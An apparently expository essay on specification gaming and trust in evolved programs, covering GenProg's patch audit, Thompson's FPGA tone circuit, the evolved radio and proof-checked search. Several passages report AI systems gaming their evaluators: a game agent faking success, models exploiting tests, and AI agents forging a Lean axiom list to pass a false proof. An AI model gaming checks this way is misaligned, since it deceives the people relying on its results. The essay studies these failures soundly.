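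When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. The physicists then changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping. The next search also found arrangements with very low energy, but these broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Their model may have been accurate for the arrangements that physicists normally study, but the search could try arrangements that no physicist would have thought to test.

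### Why rare faults matter

A fault that almost no program triggers can still decide the outcome of a long search. Suppose that each candidate has a chance *q* of being an exploit, and that candidates are independent. The chance that *n* candidates include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Let *q* be one in 10,000. A person who writes one program has a 0.01% chance of producing an exploit by accident. The chance of at least one exploit is about 1% among 100 candidates, 55% among 8,000, and 95% among 30,000. A run as long as FunSearch's, with a million candidates, would contain 100 exploits on average. An evaluator that has worked well for years on human-written programs can therefore fail in its first week of use in a search.

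Selection then spreads the exploit. Under ShinkaEvolve's rule for choosing parents, with α = 1 and 100 stored programs, the top-ranked program has about a 19% chance of being chosen, compared with 1% if every program had the same chance. An exploit that stays in first place for ten choices has about an 88% chance of being chosen at least once. Any offspring that inherit the exploit will probably also rank near the top, which leaves programs without it fewer chances to improve.

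The same reasoning explains why an unusually high score can be a sign of an exploit. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 beats the record legitimately, while one in 10,000 is an exploit that always beats it. Exploits then outnumber legitimate record-breakers ten to one, so a new record has about a 91% chance of being an exploit. The harder a score is to reach legitimately, the more suspicion it should raise.

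Robert Feldt suspected in 1997 that his search had found a fault in its test. He was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and he expected this difficult problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied such large forces that the number representing the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded almost no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

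These calculations depend heavily on *q*, which nobody knows in advance. If only one candidate in a billion is an exploit, 8,000 candidates have a 0.0008% chance of including one. If the check is exact and its code is correct, *q* is zero, and a longer search is no more likely to find an exploit.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because each candidate in an evolutionary search descends from earlier ones. This can make exploits less likely if the whole population stays far from any fault, but it can make them more likely if each small change toward a fault raises the score. For example, a creature slightly taller than its parent falls slightly farther and scores slightly better, so a search can reach the extreme version in small steps instead of a single lucky attempt.

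A suspected exploit can also turn out to be a real solution. Babak Hodjat used evolution to find rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects which of several input signals to pass on. One solution had fewer rules than seemed necessary, so the experimenters assumed that it was exploiting a bug. They ran it on every possible input, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. An exploit and a real discovery can look equally strange at first, but here the experimenters could run an exact check to find out which they had. DeepMind (2020) makes the same point about AI in general, writing that an agent's ingenuity produces a welcome new solution if the designers specified the task correctly, but can lead to gaming if they did not.

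### How far selected stories can be trusted

These stories can't show how often searches produce exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. Some of the 32 stories describe real successes or similarities to biology rather than exploits. Nobody counted the searches in which the evaluator worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution, which may well be true, but stories chosen for being surprising are weak evidence for it. They themselves suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised.

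Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues point out that they usually describe the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and leave out the evaluators that researchers had to fix along the way. Both kinds of record also miss exploits that nobody noticed. Researchers can easily spot a program that returns an empty list instead of a sorted one, but they may never notice one that fails only in rare cases.

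The central argument doesn't depend on a rate, however. A single tower that scores well for jumping is enough to show that a sensible-looking measure can have a serious fault. The experiments by Ofria and Krcah show that the first repair may not be enough. We know from how the search works that selection favors exploits with high scores, regardless of which stories people choose to tell. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular evolved program also needs to know how often programs that pass their tests are wrong, which requires a study that examined all the results.

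### An audit of evolved bug fixes

In 2012 the developers of the program-repair system GenProg reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large, widely used programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches, or proposed fixes, behind that figure, along with patches from two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They first ran each patched program on the original test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. They then examined the patches that passed to see whether they fixed the defect.

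| System | Patches examined | Correct output on all test inputs | Of these, equivalent to a single deletion | Correct fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed only 2 of the 105 defects. Even among its 110 patches that actually passed the tests, fewer than one in 20 was correct. Across all three systems, 12 of the 181 patches that passed were correct, or about one in 15.

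Most of GenProg's patches passed the tests only because the evaluator contained errors. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported that it had finished normally, and ignored the image it produced. The PHP test script was itself written in PHP, and the evaluator ran it using the patched version, so a patch could break the script that was supposed to test it. The evaluator also discarded the part of the result that would have revealed a crash, so some patches passed by crashing the test script.

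Almost all of the 110 patches that did pass had the same effect as deleting code or making the program leave a function early. Typically, the test that triggered a bug was the only one that used the affected feature, so removing the feature made every test pass. In libtiff, one safety check rejected some valid input. The patches removed the check altogether, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code on the user's computer. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

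Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove or disable code, to see how little the more elaborate search had contributed. Kali's patches passed the tests for 27 defects and were correct for 3, while GenProg's passed for 18 and were correct for 2.

They also corrected the evaluator, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the cases it had got wrong. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added tests to catch those too, GenProg produced no patches. This outcome is less encouraging than those in the stories about GenProg, where closing the loopholes eventually led to working programs. Better tests can stop a search from accepting a wrong answer, but they can't help it find a right one that it can't generate. Another system's search had included correct patches for 20 of the defects, and GenProg could make only 3 of those patches.

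Qi and colleagues judged that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did, so by their count GenProg had only 69 real bugs to fix. Deciding whether a patch is correct also takes judgment, and they had a system of their own to promote. But for each incorrect patch that passed, they supplied a test case that exposes the fault, so others can check their verdicts.

The audit is better evidence about weak tests than about evolution. RSRepair, which tries random patches without evolving them, had similar problems. In most cases, the original program already passed every test but one, so a patch could raise the score only by passing the last test. GenProg's evolution therefore had few partial improvements to build on. The results fit the first part of the arithmetic above (a search tries many candidates until one passes) better than the second (selection spreads an exploit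 through a population).

These were bad checks, as people who think checking the result is enough could point out, and the correct behavior was clear for every defect. But the tests came from real software projects, where they were useful to developers who understood the code and wanted it to work. Qi and colleagues conclude that such tests can be adequate for people but inadequate for an automatic search. They also knew which tests to add only because they had seen the wrong patches.

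Exploits can be harder to notice than an empty list, and other researchers didn't quickly notice GenProg's either. Before the audit, several papers had repeated the claim that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 defects. In one study, human developers answered questions about maintaining code that contained GenProg's patches, and Qi and colleagues found no indication that any of the developers had realized the patches were wrong.

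### From evolution to other kinds of AI

GenProg made its changes without a language model, so its error rate can't be applied directly to newer systems. Language models are trained on many sorting programs, so they are less likely to propose one that returns an empty list by accident. But they are also trained on many tests and may be better at finding ways around them.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2020 collection to other kinds of AI. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are among its authors. The paper presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. Many concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Others involve large models trained on internet data. In one case, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to appear successful.

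They mainly argue that exploits are common to systems that optimize a score, not peculiar to evolutionary algorithms. They say large pretrained models have not solved the problem and can even "supercharge" it, because a more capable system can find more ways to satisfy an objective without doing what its designers wanted. They don't conclude that people should avoid such systems, because the same process also produces discoveries, such as the unexpected moves that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, found in its matches against human champions. They recommend carefully limited objectives, rigorous verification and human scientific judgment to separate discoveries from exploits.

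Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out tests designed to provoke bad behavior and focus on surprises that arose while researchers were trying to do something else. This makes their examples more relevant to ordinary use. But the examples were still selected, so although they show that the problem exists in newer systems, they can't show whether it has become more common.

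## The view that trust requires knowing how a program works

Qi and colleagues could improve GenProg's tests only after they had seen the wrong patches. People who think trust requires understanding see this as a general problem with testing. A test gives information about the conditions in which someone ran it. They argue that we need to know why a tested design works to predict when it will stop working.

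Engineers often rely on knowing how a design works. The BC109, a common transistor, typically amplifies current by a factor of 350, but the factor varies from 200 to 800 among individual BC109s. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, explains that an amplifier built for one transistor's known factor needs only two resistors, but would fail with another BC109. Engineers therefore use a design that works whenever the factor is above a certain minimum, although it needs about four times as many extra components. Both amplifiers would pass a test on the original transistor, but an engineer who knows how they work can tell which one will keep working if the transistor is replaced.

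*Circuit Shorts*, in the electronics magazine *Elektor*, applies this reasoning to circuits that no human fully understands, and calls them "hard ― even impossible ― to fully verify and characterize". The same worry applies to the counterintuitive circuit that Google built into its AI chips.

The main evidence for this view comes from circuits that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Thompson tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation, so the candidates could use any physical effect in the chip, including effects its designers never meant anyone to use.

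### The tone circuit

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that people can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 block in one corner of the chip's 64 × 64 array of cells. Each cell can take signals from its four neighbors, compute a simple logical function of them and pass on the result. The settings for one cell take 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits describes a whole circuit. No string could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

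The circuit had to distinguish between two tones, square waves at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed neither a clock to time the waves nor a resistor and capacitor outside the chip, either of which would have made the task easy. The cells respond within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. The search therefore had to find an arrangement of cells that could measure a time roughly 100,000 times longer than their response time. Many people thought this would be impossible.

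To score a candidate, a computer loaded its 1,800 bits into the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. A separate device added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

(1/10) × |*k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings)|.

A candidate scored well if its average output was very different for the two tones, regardless of which tone gave the higher voltage. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than 1%, but when they were equal, the search got stuck on circuits that simply copied their input to their output. These circuits got a small score because the measuring device responded slightly differently to the two tones. Thompson adjusted the constants so that copying scored zero. An earlier version of the score, based only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed. Thompson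 stresses that the score must reward very small improvements.

The search started with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents it chose by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Each evaluation took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and by generation 2,550 it was producing waves that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last faults, occasional spikes in the output, disappeared at around generation 4,100. After that, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

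The waves looked absurd because the circuit was not using the chip digitally. A logic gate is a small amplifier made of transistors. Digital designers follow rules that give each gate time to settle fully on or off before its inputs change again, so they can think only in 0s and 1s. Thompson imposed no such rules, so candidate circuits could also use the voltages in between.

### Cells with no path to the output

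Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. He first traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed ("clamped") the output of each at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance fell, the program removed the clamp. By Thompson's count, the circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells.

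Some of the cells that the program couldn't clamp without harm had no path to the output. In the most extreme case, clamping one cell severely disrupted the circuit. No other cell used that cell's result, although two of the circuit's working connections ran through it. Clamping one of a few other cells, in the top left corner, had a much weaker effect, causing stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbors through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

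This part of the work also showed that a test can miss something a circuit depends on. Clamping a single cell in the top left corner made too little difference for the program to detect, but the damage was noticeable once it had clamped all the cells there. Thompson had to watch the output himself for several minutes at a time to catch rare spikes.

### Changes of temperature and place

During the search, the chip's temperature was 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. At 31°C, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz. It therefore worked at many frequencies not used in the search.

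Thompson heated the chip to 43°C by placing a 60-watt light bulb near it, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The output for the 10 kHz tone kept dropping briefly to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1 kHz tone kept jumping briefly to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit had no time reference except the behavior of its components, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range that the population had been exposed to, and Thompson thought no one could reasonably expect more. That range became part of the test because the chip happened to be at those temperatures during those weeks, not because anyone had chosen it as a requirement.

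Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 block of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

Retellings often exaggerate these results. Even Layzell, a colleague of Thompson's at Sussex, wrote that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip, although moving it within the chip lowered its score by only 7%. In one popular version, the circuit has 37 gates, five of them unconnected, and stops working if those five lose power. The circuit in Thompson's paper has 32 cells. He clamped the unconnected cells' outputs instead of cutting their power, and several of them made little difference. Dharna and colleagues note that stories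 of surprising AI behavior mostly circulate as informal anecdotes, which may be why such details change. The less dramatic version is more worrying for someone who has to rely on a circuit, because people soon notice when a circuit stops completely but may not notice an occasional wrong pulse on a warm day.

Some evolved circuits do stop working completely on a different chip or at a higher temperature. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, describe similar experiments on modern chips. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, a ring of cells that trigger one another in turn, and loaded it into four chips of the same model. It ran on all four at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it into three others. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a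 completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output dropped to zero. The circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

This comparison supports the view that understanding matters, since anyone who knows how the ring works can predict that slightly faster cells will raise its frequency slightly. But it involves only one evolved circuit, which was already unsteady on its own chip, where its frequency missed the target by as much as 100 Hz.

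### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson and Layzell later tried to find out how the tone circuit worked, partly to learn whether it might run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behavior. Some circuits do this because of their own internal dynamics, and a search that tests each candidate for a few seconds can't detect it.

They redrew the circuit as an ordinary logic diagram and divided it into three parts, A, B and C, each with feedback loops. The diagram showed that a high input breaks all the loops in A and B. The gates there settle at fixed values within 20 billionths of a second and hold them until the input falls. Part C contains a loop that holds the output steady.

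The circuit's timing made it harder to explain. The input stays high for 500 microseconds at a time in the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in the 10 kHz tone. The output changes only after the input falls, and it reaches the correct value within 0.2 microseconds. The output therefore depends on how long the input was high, even though the circuit seems to do nothing during that time.

Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in three ways. They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level while the input was high. They connected internal signals, one at a time, to a pin where they could observe them. They also built a detector out of two spare cells to catch pulses too short to see. None of these methods revealed any activity. They then simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, and later built a copy out of separate small chips,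 but neither the simulation nor the copy worked like the original.

Thompson and Layzell learned more by looking back through the evolutionary run. They found the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Part A of the final circuit oscillates in a similar way, and its first 0.1 microseconds of oscillation differ after long and short pulses. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output, which Thompson and Layzell reproduced in a simulation. The process requires precise delays in the connections from A to B and C. The mysterious unconnected cells are all beside those connections or part of them, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells.

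They couldn't explain why the length of the pulse affects part A's starting state. They ruled out hidden signals and self-heating, among other causes, and guessed that a tiny unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They did understand how the circuit used the effect to produce its output, so the common claim that nobody knows how the circuit works is only partly right.

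This was enough for Thompson and Layzell to judge that the circuit was very unlikely to misbehave suddenly after a long period of normal operation, because the whole circuit resets to a stable logical state every time the input goes high. A test of a few seconds could not have justified that conclusion, though months of testing without a failure might have.

The case supports a moderate form of the view that trust requires understanding. A partial explanation can be enough if it covers the failure people worry about. But the unexplained part of the circuit measures time, so the analysis couldn't predict how well the circuit would tolerate heat or a change of chip, and experiments were still needed to find out.

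### The evolved radio

Layzell ran experiments on a board of his own design, in which programmable switches could connect components in any arrangement. In one, he wanted an oscillator that produced a steady 25 kHz wave using ten transistors and no capacitors, although oscillators normally need a capacitor to set their timing. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe how he scored the candidates. The equipment took 20 samples of a circuit's output over 2 milliseconds and averaged its amplitude *a* and frequency *f*. If *f* was above 60 Hz, the score was

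*a* + *k* × (*f*min/*f*max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − *f*|),

where *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of the sampled frequencies and *k* is a constant. The second term rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. At or below 60 Hz, the score was just *a*, so that a circuit couldn't earn credit for the 50 Hz hum of the British electricity supply. Networks of transistors rarely oscillate by chance, and a preliminary version of the score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded amplitude even if the signal was only noise.

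Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. Apparently they were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds for the circuits to score well. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the antenna.

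Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) says nobody knows how the circuit "figured out" that a track could be an antenna. Bird and Layzell also call the device a radio, but their paper makes the result less mysterious. The score rewarded amplification, signals were present in the air, and the search kept circuits that amplified them. The headline also doesn't mention that the radio was a failed oscillator, or that half of the runs produced what Layzell wanted.

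The radio exploited its test, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem that trust requires understanding a design. A longer measurement would have revealed the unsteady frequency, even if nobody knew where the signal came from.

The circuits that worked are better evidence. Some of the successful oscillators ran until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. One of these started again when Layzell reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and they stopped when he disconnected it. Replacing an oscillator's transistors with others of the same type changed its frequency by as much as 30%. A longer test in the same room, with the same equipment plugged in, would not have revealed any of this.

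Software is less exposed to such effects. Small physical differences between digital chips don't normally affect the programs they run, so an evolved packing rule's answers don't normally depend on the processor's temperature. But a program can still depend on anything that stays the same throughout the search, as Hodjat's multiplexer depended on the order of its rules. Evolved programs are written in languages people can read, though reading them may not reveal what they depend on.

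### Is a good record enough?

Philosophers have debated whether people can be justified in trusting a process they can't follow. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to whether they should believe the result. He calls it essentially opaque if human abilities are too limited for anyone ever to know all of this. By the first definition, the tone circuit was opaque to Thompson in 1996, and less so after the later analysis. It may not be essentially opaque, since better instruments might reveal how it measures time. A simulation with trillions of steps is essentially opaque, because nobody could go through them all.

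Thomas Tymoczko raised a similar question about mathematics in 1979. Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases, which was too much work for any mathematician to do by hand. Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can follow it from start to finish and see that it is right. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon, whose colleagues eventually accept a result just because Simon says it is true. Tymoczko thought that accepting the computer's work was similar, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable. He accepted the four-color theorem but concluded that our knowledge of it depends partly on an experiment, which had not been true of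 earlier theorems.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accepted that many simulations are essentially opaque, but argued that we can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if it is reliable, meaning that it gives accurate results most of the time. They call this position computational reliabilism and list four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the software against its mathematical model and against the world, checks on whether the results hold when assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and the judgment of experts.

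Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They were justified in trusting it because it had worked for so many patients.

People who think understanding is necessary can reply that a record covers only the conditions in which someone collected it. The best circuit in Thompson's population showed no visible fault for about the last 900 generations, but only at temperatures within the same ten-degree range, so that record didn't show what would happen at 43°C. Durán and Formanek could answer that changing the conditions is one of their four sources of evidence. Thompson found the temperature limits with a light bulb and an open window, years before anyone could explain most of the circuit.

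This answer is convincing for temperature, because any engineer would think to test it, but less convincing for the soldering iron. People can vary only the conditions they think might matter, and few would think of unplugging a tool on another bench. Knowing the mechanism narrows the possibilities. Once Bird and Layzell knew that a circuit was amplifying radio signals, they could predict that it would depend on the computers nearby.

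Reliabilism is also hard to apply to a program that a search has just produced, because the program has no track record. One could instead use the search method's record, meaning how often the programs it accepted turned out to be right. GenProg would have done poorly by this measure, because most of the patches it accepted were wrong. Reliabilism therefore requires evidence about how often similar programs fail, even though it doesn't require anyone to explain the program. For most new searches, nobody has collected that evidence.

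### Testing on several chips at once

Layzell describes how some engineers would rather treat an evolved circuit as a black box and study only its external behavior. He admits that analyzing a circuit may waste time if it leads only to speculation, but thinks electronics could gain a great deal from learning which physical effects evolved circuits use.

In the original paper, Thompson responded to the tone circuit's sensitivity by proposing a change to the test. Every candidate would be evaluated on about ten chips from separate batches, kept at different temperatures and with different supply voltages. A candidate would score well only if it worked under all these conditions. The chips could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer. He thought this might make a general solution easier to find than a specialized one, but he didn't promise that it would work.

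Layzell considered other solutions and found them worse. Changing the temperature of one chip during each evaluation would be impractical, since an evaluation may last only a second and rapid heating and cooling can damage the chip. Allowing only components that are insensitive to temperature would severely restrict the search and might not help. The manufacturer had rated the gates in Thompson's chip for a wide range of temperatures, but the tone circuit used gate properties that the rating didn't cover. Layzell cautioned that using several chips might also prevent a search from finding useful physical effects.

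Thompson carried out a smaller version of the plan and described it in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Whitley and colleagues, he named the equipment the Evolvatron. He continued evolving the final population from the tone experiment on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. These conditions were temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging, the surrounding electronics, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the chip. At least some robustness to them evolved in four cases out of five.

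This is a strong reply to the claim that only an explanation can make a design trustworthy. The first circuit had failed outside a narrow range of conditions, and Thompson widened that range without first finding out how the circuit measured time. But five chips cannot represent every combination of conditions. If each of the seven conditions had only two settings, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a circuit might work at high temperature or low voltage alone but fail when both occur together.

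Varying the test doesn't always lead to a general solution, either. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, a task with only 64 possible inputs. They scored candidates first on a fixed selection of the inputs, then on a new random selection in every generation. Neither search found a circuit that worked on all 64. They could have solved the problem by testing every input, but that is impossible for a circuit with 80 input pins. It has 2⁸⁰ possible inputs, and testing each one once, at a million tests per second, would take about 38 billion years.

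Another approach is to forbid designs that could depend on the wrong things. A group in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved digital circuits in simulation and allowed no feedback loops, so the circuits couldn't rely on the exact timing of the simulated gates. The circuits behaved the same way in a real chip, apart from a short delay. The group didn't need to understand any particular circuit, because they knew in advance how every circuit without loops would behave. FunSearch's fixed skeleton protects its cap sets in a similar way. But such a rule also excludes circuits like Thompson's, which needed its loops to distinguish the tones with so few cells.

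Thompson did not need that kind of restriction, but he still needed to know something about the circuit he was trying to improve. He chose the seven conditions because changing them had affected the circuit's performance, which someone testing a design for the first time would not know.

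## The view that a proof can replace testing and understanding

Thompson could vary only the conditions he suspected would matter. A proof about a program doesn't depend on such guesses, because it can cover every possible input. Supporters of proof think this answers both main worries about evolved programs. They argue that a search can't exploit untested inputs if the proof covers them all, and that nobody has to understand a strange program if a computer has checked a proof that it is correct.

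In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a safety policy. The user checks the proof before running the program, so they don't have to trust the author or read the code. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to search. A candidate can come from any source, but it can win only if it comes with a valid proof.

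### What a proof checker does

The specification for a program that sorts lists has two parts: the output must be in order, and it must hold the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. If the specification didn't require the same number of each element, an output of 1, 3 would meet it for the input 3, 1, 3, even though one of the 3s is missing.

A test runs the program on some lists and checks both parts. It gives no information about other lists, and nobody can try them all because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of just ten 32-bit numbers.

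Unlike a test, a proof can cover every possible input. Insertion sort, for example, builds a second list by taking the elements one at a time and putting each just before the first larger one, or at the end if none is larger. At the start, the program has taken no elements and the second list is empty, so the list is in order and holds exactly the elements taken so far. Suppose both statements are true at some point, and the program inserts the next element, *x*. Everything before *x* is no larger than *x*, and everything after it is larger, so the list is still in order. The program has added *x* and removed nothing, so the list still holds exactly the elements taken so far. Both statements are therefore still true when the program has taken every element. This argument does not depend on the length of the list or the values in it, so it covers every input.

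For a computer to check this argument, someone has to write the program, the specification and every step in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, then confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or theorems it has already checked. The kernel doesn't need to find the proof, so a language model can write it. Even if the proof is long, unreadable and produced after hundreds of failures, it is as valid as a mathematician's if the kernel accepts it.

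### What people still have to trust

Anyone relying on a proof has to trust other software besides the kernel. Jain and colleagues used an audit program to confirm that each of their proofs relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. The program read the list of axioms from a log. When they set AI agents to attack the system, the agents found that a Lean file can print any text, including a false list of axioms. The audit had accepted a forged proof of "False", a statement from which anything follows. The replacement program gets the list directly from Lean, and a regular test now checks that it rejects a fake axiom.

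Extra axioms can also cause trouble without any forgery. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent improve an existing proof about Grothendieck's constant, which limits how far the answers to certain hard optimization problems can differ from the answers to easier versions. The proof contains a quantity, *C*ᵣ, and a smaller *C*ᵣ gives a better final result. Lean is slow at heavy numerical work, so Li and colleagues entered the numerical estimates as axioms and had separate software recompute each one.

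The agent brought *C*ᵣ down from about 8 × 10¹⁴ to 1/268,000. Then, in May 2026, the system itself discovered that the numerical software had been cutting off an infinite series after a fixed number of terms, with no bound on the part it left out. Lean had correctly checked that the conclusions followed from the axioms, but the axioms had no sound support. After repairs, the best value was 2/7, about 77,000 times larger. With sound numerics, the formula behind the 1/268,000 record gave about 0.37, worse than the 0.28 from a much earlier version's formula. For more than half of the run, the agent had been improving a number that didn't measure what everyone thought it did. This is the kind of fault that people who hold the second view warn about, and it was in the part of the evaluator that Lean doesn't check.

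The repaired theorem about *C*ᵣ rests on 16 axioms: Lean's three, three numerical bounds, and ten other mathematical facts that the proof assumes. This is not a serious problem, because most of the ten come from published work, but someone has to read the list to know what the computer has verified.

The specification needs the most trust. GenProg's sorting program, which always returned an empty list, passed tests that checked only whether the output was in order. Proving the same requirement would not expose the fault. An empty list has no elements out of order, so the program meets the requirement on every input, and Lean would accept a proof of this in a few lines even though the program is useless. Completing the specification is easy for sorting because everyone knows what sorting is, but for most software, deciding what to specify is a large part of the work.

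### From a score to a theorem

The Kakeya sets that AlphaEvolve found show how a proof can cover cases that scoring can't. For any single prime *p*, a computer can check such a set exactly by confirming that it contains a line in every direction and counting its points. A three-dimensional grid has *p*² + *p* + 1 directions, or 31 when *p* = 5. But there are infinitely many primes, and a good score on the ones tested doesn't show that the construction works for the rest.

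Georgiev and colleagues closed this gap with the proof that Deep Think found and AlphaProof formalized in Lean. The proof covers every prime *p* that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and gives an exact formula for the size of the set. For *p* = 13, the formula gives 697 of the 2,197 points. For *p* = 7, which leaves remainder 3, it gives 128.5. The size of a set must be a whole number, so an exact formula of this form needs the condition on *p*.

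AlphaProof couldn't formalize the arguments in four and five dimensions, so people had to check them by hand. Formalizing a proof is often harder than its length suggests, because a mathematician can cite a textbook theorem in half a line, but in Lean someone must first have proved that theorem. Li and colleagues report that gaps in Lean's mathematical library often block full formalization.

A proof checked by hand may be good mathematics, but it needs readers who understand it, and much of the appeal of a proof was that it would make such readers unnecessary. The Kakeya work also benefited from some luck, because the winning program had a structure that Deep Think could prove things about. The search selected programs by their scores alone, and nothing in it made such a structure likely.

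### Putting proof inside the search

Jain and colleagues made provability one of the criteria for selecting candidates. One of their problems covers roughly the last meter of a spacecraft docking. A candidate consists of a controller, which sets the thrust, and a certificate, a formula *V* that measures how far the spacecraft is from resting at its target. The checker has to show that every time step multiplies *V* by at most some factor *ρ* below 1, so that after *n* steps *V* is at most *ρ*ⁿ times its starting value. In one typical run *ρ* was 0.772, so after 38 steps *V* had fallen to at most 1/18,600 of its starting value. This guaranteed that the spacecraft was within 2 cm of the target and moving at no more than 2 cm per second. The same certificate shows that the spacecraft never exceeds a speed limit on the way.

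The search changes only the numbers in these formulas and writes no code. Each check uses exact fractions and takes milliseconds, and the best designs also have a proof in Lean.

Jain and colleagues tested whether checking during the search matters, using random changes in place of a language model. Two searches ranked controllers by the same simulated cost. One reserved half of the places among the survivors for candidates with valid certificates, and the other ignored certificates. Each search produced 10,120 new designs over 20 runs.

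| | Search that kept certified designs | Search that ignored certificates |
|---|---|---|
| New designs | 10,120 | 10,120 |
| Designs with a valid certificate | 515 | 0 |
| Controllers given a new certificate afterwards | not tried | 2 of 9,399 |

For the last row, Jain and colleagues took every controller from the second search that passed a quick numerical stability test and looked for a certificate that would fit it. They found one for two of the controllers. The others may also have been safe, since a different kind of certificate might have worked. But anyone who evolves a program first and tries to prove it correct later may be unable to find a proof for the winner.

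The language models contributed little to the guarantees. Designs proposed by the two best models reached median guarantees of 38 and 38.5 steps. A conventional optimizer that also tuned the certificate reached 40, and a statistical test showed no clear difference between it and either model.

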